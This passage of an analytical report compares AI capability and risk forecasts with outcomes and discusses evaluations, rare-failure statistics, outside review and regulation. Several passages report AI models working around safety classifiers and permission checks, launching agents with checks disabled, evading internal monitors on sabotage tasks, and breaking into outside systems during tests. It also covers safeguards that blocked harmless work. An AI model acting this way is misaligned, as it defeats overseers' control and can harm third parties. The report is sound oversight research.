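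Taking 41% as the limit of these agents' ability would therefore underestimate what they can do for a user who knows what to ask. But the effect of a hint is only partly an elicitation gap, because the tasks also test whether an agent notices which evidence matters, and a hint can do some of that noticing for it. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so the best scores have a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points either way.

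The cleanest way to measure an elicitation gap is to test the same model at release and again months later, with the best prompts and tools available by then. None of these studies did that. METR's second experiment changed the models and the tools together, while Rodriguez and colleagues compared models from different years. The results show that ability and usefulness rose, but not how much of the rise better elicitation alone would have produced.

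### When experts expected AI to reach a level

Experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a virology test, and later overestimated the test's practical importance. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters, asked when AI would match a top team of virologists on the test. The median answer was after 2030.

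Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3, a model from 2025, already matched such a team. The median forecast was therefore at least five years late. This error was optimistic because the experts thought the capability would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

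Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial, expecting too much from the models. After they learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

The risk depends on how soon models reach a given ability and on how much that ability helps someone cause harm. Experts expected models to reach the ability later than they did and, at least for the 2025 models, overestimated how much it would help in practice. These errors partly offset each other, but one can't simply be subtracted from the other, because the surveys covered different outcomes and one error is measured in years and the other in success rates.

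### Cyber tests and real attacks

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on AISI's simulated company network, a small and weakly defended "cyber range". The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Extending the trend would therefore have underestimated the model's ability to exploit flaws, making the forecast too optimistic about risk. The evidence doesn't show whether a forecast of its ability to find flaws would have erred in the same way.

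AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate under those conditions is above about 78%.

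*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI thought its test would hold "for a lot longer". The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to an AFP story on Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Without a recorded date for when AISI expected a model to succeed, nobody can calculate the size of the error.

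The result also shows the danger of treating failure on one hard test as the limit of a model's capability. GPT-6 Astra had solved none of the challenges in Irregular's "Elite" class, yet it beat AISI's hardest range. The results are consistent because the tests involved different tasks, but someone who had seen only Irregular's result might have expected the model to fail on AISI's range.

The range was easier than a real company network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result overstates what most users of the public version could do. But the model worked without human help, and its quickest run used only about $50 of computing. A skilled attacker with a larger budget might get more out of the model.

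*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports a 24 November statement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

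This matches NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without changing what attackers want. The field evidence is not enough to show that the AISI result overstates the danger, because the NCSC mostly saw attackers with cheaper models, while AISI tested two of OpenAI's strongest with their safeguards off. The attacks also began before AISI published its result, so they cannot show what attackers would do with a model that capable.

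Incident reports are also hard to turn into a success rate, because they count attacks that someone noticed and reported but not failed attempts. If the number of incidents doubles, attackers may have become twice as successful or may have tried twice as often. A fair check of the range result would need authorised tests of the same model against real, defended networks, with a record of every attempt.

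Field evidence can also arrive late. Alexander Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), published on 3 November, reports that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks, though these exploited familiar weaknesses. A period without a rise in attacks is therefore weak evidence that a test result was too high. The NCSC responded to the range result without waiting for such attacks, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

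### The cases side by side

| Case | Predicted | Observed | Direction of error | Same thing measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, early 2025 | 24% less time with AI; experts said 38 to 39% | 19% more time | Usefulness overestimated | Yes |
| The 2025 result used as a forecast for newer tools | 19% more time | 4 to 18% less, probably an underestimate | Usefulness underestimated | Nearly; the participants and tasks changed |
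| Novices with AI in the laboratory | 27% succeed | 5.2% succeed | Usefulness overestimated | Yes |
| Virology test used as a guide to laboratory help | o3 beats 94% of experts | No significant gain in completed work | Usefulness overestimated | No |
| Date when AI matches top virologists on the test | After 2030 | 2025 | Ability underestimated | Yes |
| Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws | Earlier trend | About seven months ahead | Ability underestimated | Yes |
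| AISI's hardest range | Expected to hold much longer | 12 successes in 12 runs | Ability underestimated | Yes, but without a recorded date |
| AISI's range used as a guide to real attacks | Model breaks into a hardened network | More attacks, on familiar weaknesses | Unknown | No |

Five cases compare a prediction with an outcome of the same kind, excluding the reuse of the 2025 result. The two predictions about people working with AI were too high, and the three about models' performance on tests were too low. This fits the two mechanisms, but five cases are too few to establish a rule. Even five errors in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

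The cases are also unlikely to be typical. Researchers and journalists have more reason to write about a surprising result than about a forecast that came true. Some organisations appear more than once, and the trials with human participants used models that are now more than a year old.

### Why there is no average error for AI

No pooled dataset comparable to the solar fleet studies appears to exist for AI evaluations. kWh Analytics could average results across hundreds of plants because each had a forecast and a meter reading in the same unit. The AI cases are measured variously in minutes, success rates and dates, and only some have a prediction recorded beforehand.

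Some dangerous capabilities have no public test score to compare with an outcome. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none covering self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight.

Analysts could express many of the cases as a ratio of outcome to forecast, such as 5.2 ÷ 27 = 0.19 for the novices with AI, but they would need many more cases for a useful average. Suppose the ratios typically vary by a factor of three around their middle value. With five independent cases, analysts could estimate that value only to within a factor of about 2.6, and with 50 cases, to within about 1.4. In the solar example, 50 plants were enough to measure the average shortfall to within 2 percentage points.

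Without such a dataset, nobody can justify one correction for all AI evaluations. Raising every estimate by a fixed percentage might improve tests that miss a model's ability, but it would worsen forecasts like the one for the laboratory novices. A low score on a dangerous capability test is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability if the evaluator had little time or few tools. A high score shows that the model may be able to help someone, but it doesn't measure how often that person would succeed.

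In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) propose a way to connect test scores with performance at work. They rate how much each test item demands of 18 abilities, such as memory and planning, and estimate the level of demand at which a model starts to fail. They compare this to knowing the height a high jumper can clear, which is more useful than knowing that the jumper cleared 85% of attempts at unknown heights. An organisation could then check which abilities matter most for a new task. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on synthetic agents with known abilities, and say that it does not replace a workplace trial.

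More trials would supply the missing comparisons. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about the same as developing a leading biology benchmark, according to METR's essay. Four new frontier models came out during it, so a trial for every release would be impractical. The essay proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use in between. Parry and colleagues' respondents expect 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if the trial is repeated with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

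## What to do when the predicted harm is too rare to count

Solar analysts found the bias in yield estimates because a few hundred plants produce thousands of monthly output readings. The harms that most worry AI developers, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, should never happen, so nobody can count occurrences to check a forecast that they are very unlikely. A developer can still check parts of the reasoning behind the forecast, or apply strong safeguards without waiting to find out whether the forecast is right.

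### What a clean record shows

Suppose a failure has probability *p* in each conversation, and *n* independent conversations contain none. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 1 million conversations pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be three in a million, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a year would have 3,000 failures a year.

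Williams and colleagues acknowledge that deployment simulation has this limit. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. They would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These odds also apply only to conversations drawn at random from ordinary use, whereas an attacker searches for a prompt that works.

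Years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence. In the survey of biosecurity experts, the estimated yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3% without a certain AI capability and 1.5% with it. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.012. Favouring the lower estimate by 20 to 1 would take about 250 such years. OpenAI similarly cautions in its GPT-6 Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

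### Why more time may not help

A forecast of harm can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose an evaluator predicts that 200 people a year would use an unprotected model for a serious cyberattack. The developer adds a filter that stops 95% of them, and 10 succeed. Comparing 200 with 10 would suggest that the forecast was 20 times too high, even though it was exactly right about the unprotected model. Solar forecasters rarely face this problem, because a yield forecast doesn't affect how much sunlight the panels receive.

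The evaluator could record two forecasts, one with the filter and one without. Real use would test the first, but the second would need a controlled experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that these are the same model with different safeguards, and that only vetted users get the less restricted Mythos. Comparing the two shows what the safeguards block, but not what the public would do without them, because the vetted users are unlikely to include many attackers.

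Models also change before much evidence accumulates. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A clean record for one version supports a claim about the next only if the two behave alike. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials provide no information about future ones.

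Many capability tests were never forecasts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. It cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of instances of a common type of memory flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

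Developers hope to see weaker warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart object that the ability could appear at the same time as the signs, or so soon after them that it arrives before the next test. They add that a model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal use. Comparing forecasts with outcomes after release would then be too late.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that failed tests are more useful, because a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed under real conditions. For example, a model that can't exploit a planted flaw when shown the code that contains it will probably struggle to find one in a large program. This is a reasonable way to clear weak models, provided the evaluators have tried good tools, as the GPT-4 Turbo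 case shows. It helps less with the strongest models, which often pass the easy tests.

### Splitting a risk claim into links

Some steps toward a harm can be measured even if the harm itself never occurs. Suppose a developer claims that its public model adds a one-in-1,000 chance per year that a novice will cause a biological catastrophe. The claim could rest on three estimates.

| Link | Estimate | Possible check | Time needed |
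|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts that would end in catastrophe if the laboratory work succeeded | 1 a year | None that is reliable | Unknown |
| Share of these people who get past the model's safeguards | 2% | Pay outside testers to try | Weeks |
| How much the model then raises their chance of completing the laboratory work | 5 percentage points | Randomized trial with harmless materials | Months |

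The yearly risk is 1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

The safeguards are the easiest part of the estimate to check. If 150 testers try to get past them and all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% on the success rate, which supports the estimate. If 15 succeed, the success rate is about 10% and the yearly risk rises to one in 200. The result is only useful if the testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

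Measuring how much the model helps takes longer. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices had about 77 people in each group, too few to distinguish a gain of 5 points from none. Measuring a 5-point gain to within 2.5 points would take roughly 1,000 people per group, or about $25 million at the trial's cost per participant.

Expert opinion is easier to collect but less precise. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the help Mythos 5.1 gave them on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it 0.

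The first link, the number of serious attempts, remains a guess because people planning attacks hide their plans. If there are ten serious attempts a year instead of one, the risk is ten times higher, however carefully the developer has tested the other links. The links may also depend on each other. People who can get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than the average novice, and if the model raises their chance of success by 15 percentage points instead of 5, the risk triples. So although a few months of testing could show that the one-in-1,000 claim is badly wrong, it could not confirm the claim.

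### Near misses and lesser incidents

Anthropic has already revised a risk judgement without waiting for a catastrophe. In July 2026 it assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low". By September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Neither rating has a number, so nobody can say how large the revision was.

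Small incidents are common enough to forecast. According to Anthropic, monitoring of internal use found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rarely launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. At a rate of 0.005%, a million responses would contain 50 cases, enough to test a prediction for the next model.

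Turning such a count into a probability of catastrophe is much harder. If one in 1,000 of these incidents leads to serious harm, the expected number of serious cases from 50 incidents is 0.05, but if the fraction is one in a million, the expected number is 0.00005. Nobody has observed enough serious cases to choose between these figures.

A fall in the count can also mislead, because a model may have become better at avoiding detection. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. A developer could estimate what share of incidents its monitors miss by planting known incidents among the records. If the monitors catch 60 of 100 planted incidents and flag 30 real ones, the true number is about 50, assuming the real ones are equally easy to spot. Outsiders see only the incidents that a developer chooses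 or is legally required to report.

### Testing risky conversations more often

Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rare failures by oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the distortion. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns a risky subject, and the model fails in one of every 10,000 of those. If it never fails elsewhere, the overall rate is one in 10 million. A random sample of 1 million conversations would contain about 1,000 risky ones and an expected 0.1 failures. A sample of 1 million risky conversations would contain about 100 failures. The developer then weights the result by the share of risky conversations in real use:

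(100 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in 10 million

With 100 failures, the random error is only about 20% either way, but the developer also needs to know what share of conversations are risky. If that share doubles after release, the forecast will be half the actual rate. The method also misses failures in conversations that nobody considered risky. To guard against this, the developer could draw half of the sample from ordinary use, although that half would be too small to reveal failures as rare as one in 10 million.

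Li and colleagues address failures that nobody has thought of by putting an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. Their method works like a bet that this chance is below a chosen level, such as 10%. The stake grows after each session with nothing new and shrinks after each new kind of failure. If the chance were still 10% or more, the stake would have at most a 5% probability of ever growing 20-fold. Once it does, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. This guarantee holds even if the developer checks the stake after every session.

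Li and colleagues tried this on records of real coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. Bringing the bound below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. When an AI judge did much of the labelling, one version of the method needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions. A developer can use the method to decide when to stop looking for ordinary faults, but reaching a bound of one in 10 million would take around 30 million sessions or more, even if none revealed anything new.

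### Releasing in stages

A developer can also limit the damage while it gathers evidence by releasing a model to a few users first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Anthropic first allowed only a handful of organizations to use such a model, then released a public version with added safeguards less than three months later. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra at first, then made it more widely available to its staff as a coding agent.

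If *n* conversations in one stage of a release produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (the rule of three, at 95% confidence). A next stage with ten times as many conversations could then produce about 30 failures. That risk is acceptable if the first failure is minor and the developer can withdraw access, but a staged release offers little protection if the first failure is the catastrophe.

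The first users may also differ from later ones. Records from vetted organizations can show how often a model deletes files by mistake, but they are little help in estimating how often members of the public will try to misuse the model.

### Scoring an evaluator's smaller predictions

An evaluator who makes many checkable predictions builds a record that others can use to judge the predictions that can't be checked. If an evaluator gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, about three should occur. If 12 do, the evaluator is almost certainly too optimistic, because accurate predictions would produce a result that bad less than once in 10,000 times. kWh Analytics made a similar comparison and found that solar output fell below the one-year P99 in 6.3% of cases instead of 1%.

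Anthropic already divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims, many with a stated likelihood. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. Scoring such claims would require replacing the words with numbers and naming the evidence that would count against each one.

A good forecasting record only partly predicts accuracy on new questions. The superforecasters' estimate of how often novices with AI would succeed in the laboratory trial was closer than the whole group's, but still about three times too high. Accurate forecasts of 1% risks also wouldn't show that someone can tell a risk of one in a million from one in 10,000.

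### Acting because a capability cannot be ruled out

When developers cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, they sometimes apply the safeguards meant for that capability without waiting for a reliable forecast. This is called precautionary classification. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes such a decision from July 2025. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for that capability.

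Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 provides a more recent example. Its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The test results pointed towards this capability without settling the matter:

- Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.
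- It scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.22.
- It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens in a test of designing DNA that evades safety screening.

Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to be fully sure whether a model passes the threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it. It gave the new model the matching protections, including classifiers that check conversations in real time and security against model theft. The second threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, but still restricted access to some biology research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

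A year without an attack would not show that these precautions were unnecessary, but later tests can show whether a developer was right to suspect the capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, because it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. By 3 September the company had concluded that Astra did reach that level. A developer could keep a list of such decisions. If later tests confirmed none of ten suspected capabilities, its trigger for precautions would probably be too sensitive, and if they confirmed all ten, the developer might be acting too late.

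Such a record requires further testing after the safeguards are in place, when developers have less reason to do it. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the model has the relevant protections. The thresholds can also be too vague to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the November model did not reach CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not explained what higher score would have changed its decision.

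### What precaution costs

Precautionary safeguards also block harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, by about 5.1 points, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85% to cut false alarms, but continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology.

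How much safeguards disadvantage users depends on what would have happened without them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that users should not compare the restricted Fable 5 with an unrestricted version. The safeguards passed about 5% of ordinary requests to Opus, a weaker model, but without them users would have had only Opus for every request. This is a good defence of the safeguards if Anthropic would otherwise have withheld Fable 5.

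A lender's margin also reduces the loan when the forecast was right. In the 100 GWh example, an unnecessary 6% haircut reduced it by 8%. But a lender can find out that its margin is wrong, because it loses business if the margin is too wide and sees missed payments if it is too narrow. An AI developer hears complaints about blocked requests within days but never sees the catastrophe that a safeguard prevented, so the evidence it has favours weaker safeguards. Anthropic's 85% reduction may have been right, but a year without incidents afterwards could not confirm it. Tests of how easily attackers get past the remaining safeguards would be more informative.

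The lender also risks mainly its own money and can lose no more than the loan. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no say in releasing the model, so the developer's commercial interest may not justify as much caution as the public would want.

Suppose extra safeguards cost $100 million a year in lost work, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The safeguards are worth their cost if they lower the yearly probability of catastrophe by at least one in 10,000. A bank can use the output of a few hundred solar plants to decide how much to discount a yield forecast, but by the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show from outcomes alone that a yearly risk is below one in 10,000.

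## Who keeps the forecasts, sees the outcomes and publishes the comparison

The US solar comparisons depended on public output data, private records that owners shared with kWh Analytics, several engineering firms estimating the same quantity, and owners, lenders and insurers who stood to lose money if an estimate was too high. Nobody had created these conditions in order to make the comparisons.

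Few of these conditions exist for AI. A developer usually writes the forecast, holds the data that could contradict it, and decides what to publish.

### Who holds the outcome data

No public agency collects monthly figures on how AI models behave. The developer has user conversations, records of blocked requests and logs of its staff's own use. Outsiders can run their own tests or use old public chats, but OpenAI's researchers got less accurate forecasts from old public chats than from recent private data.

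Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search relied on an AI agent and missed some transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling records for METR, and the missed transcripts contained the fourth case, from January 2026.

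Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

METR's request for records therefore led to a correction, although METR could not have run the search itself. A forecast of three incidents would have looked right in July and too low by September. The final count also relies on Claude's judgement of other Claude models, so it could miss conduct that Claude does not recognise as a problem.

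Failures of AI safeguards can stay hidden longer than failures at solar plants. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers. If a solar plant's inverters failed for eleven months, anyone could see the drop in the public output data.

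### Pooled records

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest AI counterpart to the solar owners' shared database. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered the same month at all four and assessed the risk that AI agents inside a company could start operating outside its control. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

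The pilot was a risk assessment, so it did not produce pairs of forecasts and outcomes like those kWh Analytics could average. A repeat could produce them if the four companies predicted each quarter how often their agents would work around a permission check. METR would then have 16 comparisons after a year.

Organisations that use AI could also share the cost of measuring it. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, a forum at Virginia State University whose sponsors pay for large trials without having to reveal their data. In these trials, remote participants use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks. FRAME plans to publish regular indicators of how useful the systems are and where people struggle with them. Schwartz and Waters object to reporting figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" without stating what the 11% refers to, for which users and under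 which conditions.

Such trials could test forecasts of how much a model helps people, as METR's trial with programmers did. They cannot show how often a released model misbehaves in real use, because recruits work on set tasks and developers keep their records private.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nearest AI counterpart to a second yield estimate is an outside review of a developer's risk report.

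In a review METR published on 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

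This reason for agreeing applies only to the models of that time. If the risk is low because capability is limited, every more capable model weakens the argument, even if nothing has gone wrong. The two judgements are also based on the same evidence, like two yield estimates made from the same sunshine data, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

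The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that had led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since details of a monitoring failure could help someone evade the monitors. But the omission gave public readers a more optimistic picture than the reviewers had.

METR had far more access for its next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used extensive non-public data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

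METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, so withholding it was a greater loss than withholding unambiguous evidence would have been.

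An evaluator can also assess the redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, and METR judged the redactions against four criteria. Readers who trust METR can then tell whether the public version is a fair summary.

Outside reviews can expose a weak argument before any outcome is known. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low", and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic rated the risk "low" in the August edition and sounded less sure of its rating because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

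### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic chose METR and controls its access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Under this arrangement the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can still withhold much of the evidence, as the November redactions show.

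Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banking, arguing that METR has too few staff, is not independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

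METR's published criticism is evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. It rejected the "very low" rating in May, and in November it said the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. But in the 2026 reviews of the August report, METR still agreed that the risk was low, so those reviews do not show what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a model.

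METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than an engineer hired by a solar developer. It is a non-profit that raises donations and has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Other evaluators, such as Irregular, are businesses. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the AI developer for access, and a developer that can choose among evaluators may favour a lenient one, as solar developers may favour engineers who give high estimates.

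A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a fee on all developers, but it would still have few people to choose from. In the policy paper by Mougan and colleagues on AI evaluations in the EU, one co-author lists both the European AI Office and METR as affiliations, and another declares a financial stake in Irregular.

### Who bears the loss

An inflated P50 costs a solar plant's owners money every year, but an AI developer may never suffer a loss from underestimating a catastrophic risk.

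Insurance could give someone else a financial reason to check the forecasts. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. As with solar insurance, the insurer has to estimate performance beforehand and compare the estimate with what happens. These policies suit common errors, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, because there are enough cases for insurers to set a price.

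Catastrophic risk is much harder to insure. A $100 million policy would cover 0.01% of a $1 trillion loss, and an insurer would have no past claims to learn from. Some insurers are also limiting their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies.

### What the rules require

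Neither the EU's code of practice nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to compare a recorded prediction with its outcome. The US government's main publication on monitoring AI after release sets no requirements.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops. The workshops included participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. One reason the report gives for monitoring a released system is to validate that it operates "reliably and as expected". That requires someone to write down what they expect first, but the report does not tell developers to do so. It describes validated methods as still at an early stage and lists poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents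 among the obstacles.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each such risk and monitor their models after release. They must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their current models, and make their best efforts to collect information relevant to that estimate.

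The code therefore requires a forecast that later events could contradict and some of the data needed to check it, but it does not require anyone to score the forecast. The AI Office receives the developers' risk reports, while the public may see only summaries.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and most of its duties apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. If they redact anything, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could use the original to check an old assessment against later events, but the law does not require anyone to do this.

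| | NIST AI 800-4 | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Advisory report | Voluntary code linked to a binding law | Binding law |
| Monitoring after release | Describes methods and gaps | Required | No set measurements; the framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical incidents |
| Incident reports | None required | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
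| Updates | None required | At least every six months for a provider's most capable models on the market | Framework review every year; summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Recorded prediction | None required | Probability and severity of harm; date of reaching a higher risk tier | Summary of the risk assessment, with no set form |
| Comparison with outcome | None required | None required | None required |

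Mandatory incident reports would supply only part of the missing outcome data, because they would miss many of the smaller incidents that could test a forecast. SB 53 covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Anthropic's four break-ins probably fall outside these categories, since the company reported no injuries and described no deception of its own staff.

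SB 53 and the EU rules penalize developers for breaking a duty, such as failing to report an incident. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold. The EU maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that follows the procedures and makes an honest but badly wrong forecast may owe nothing. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

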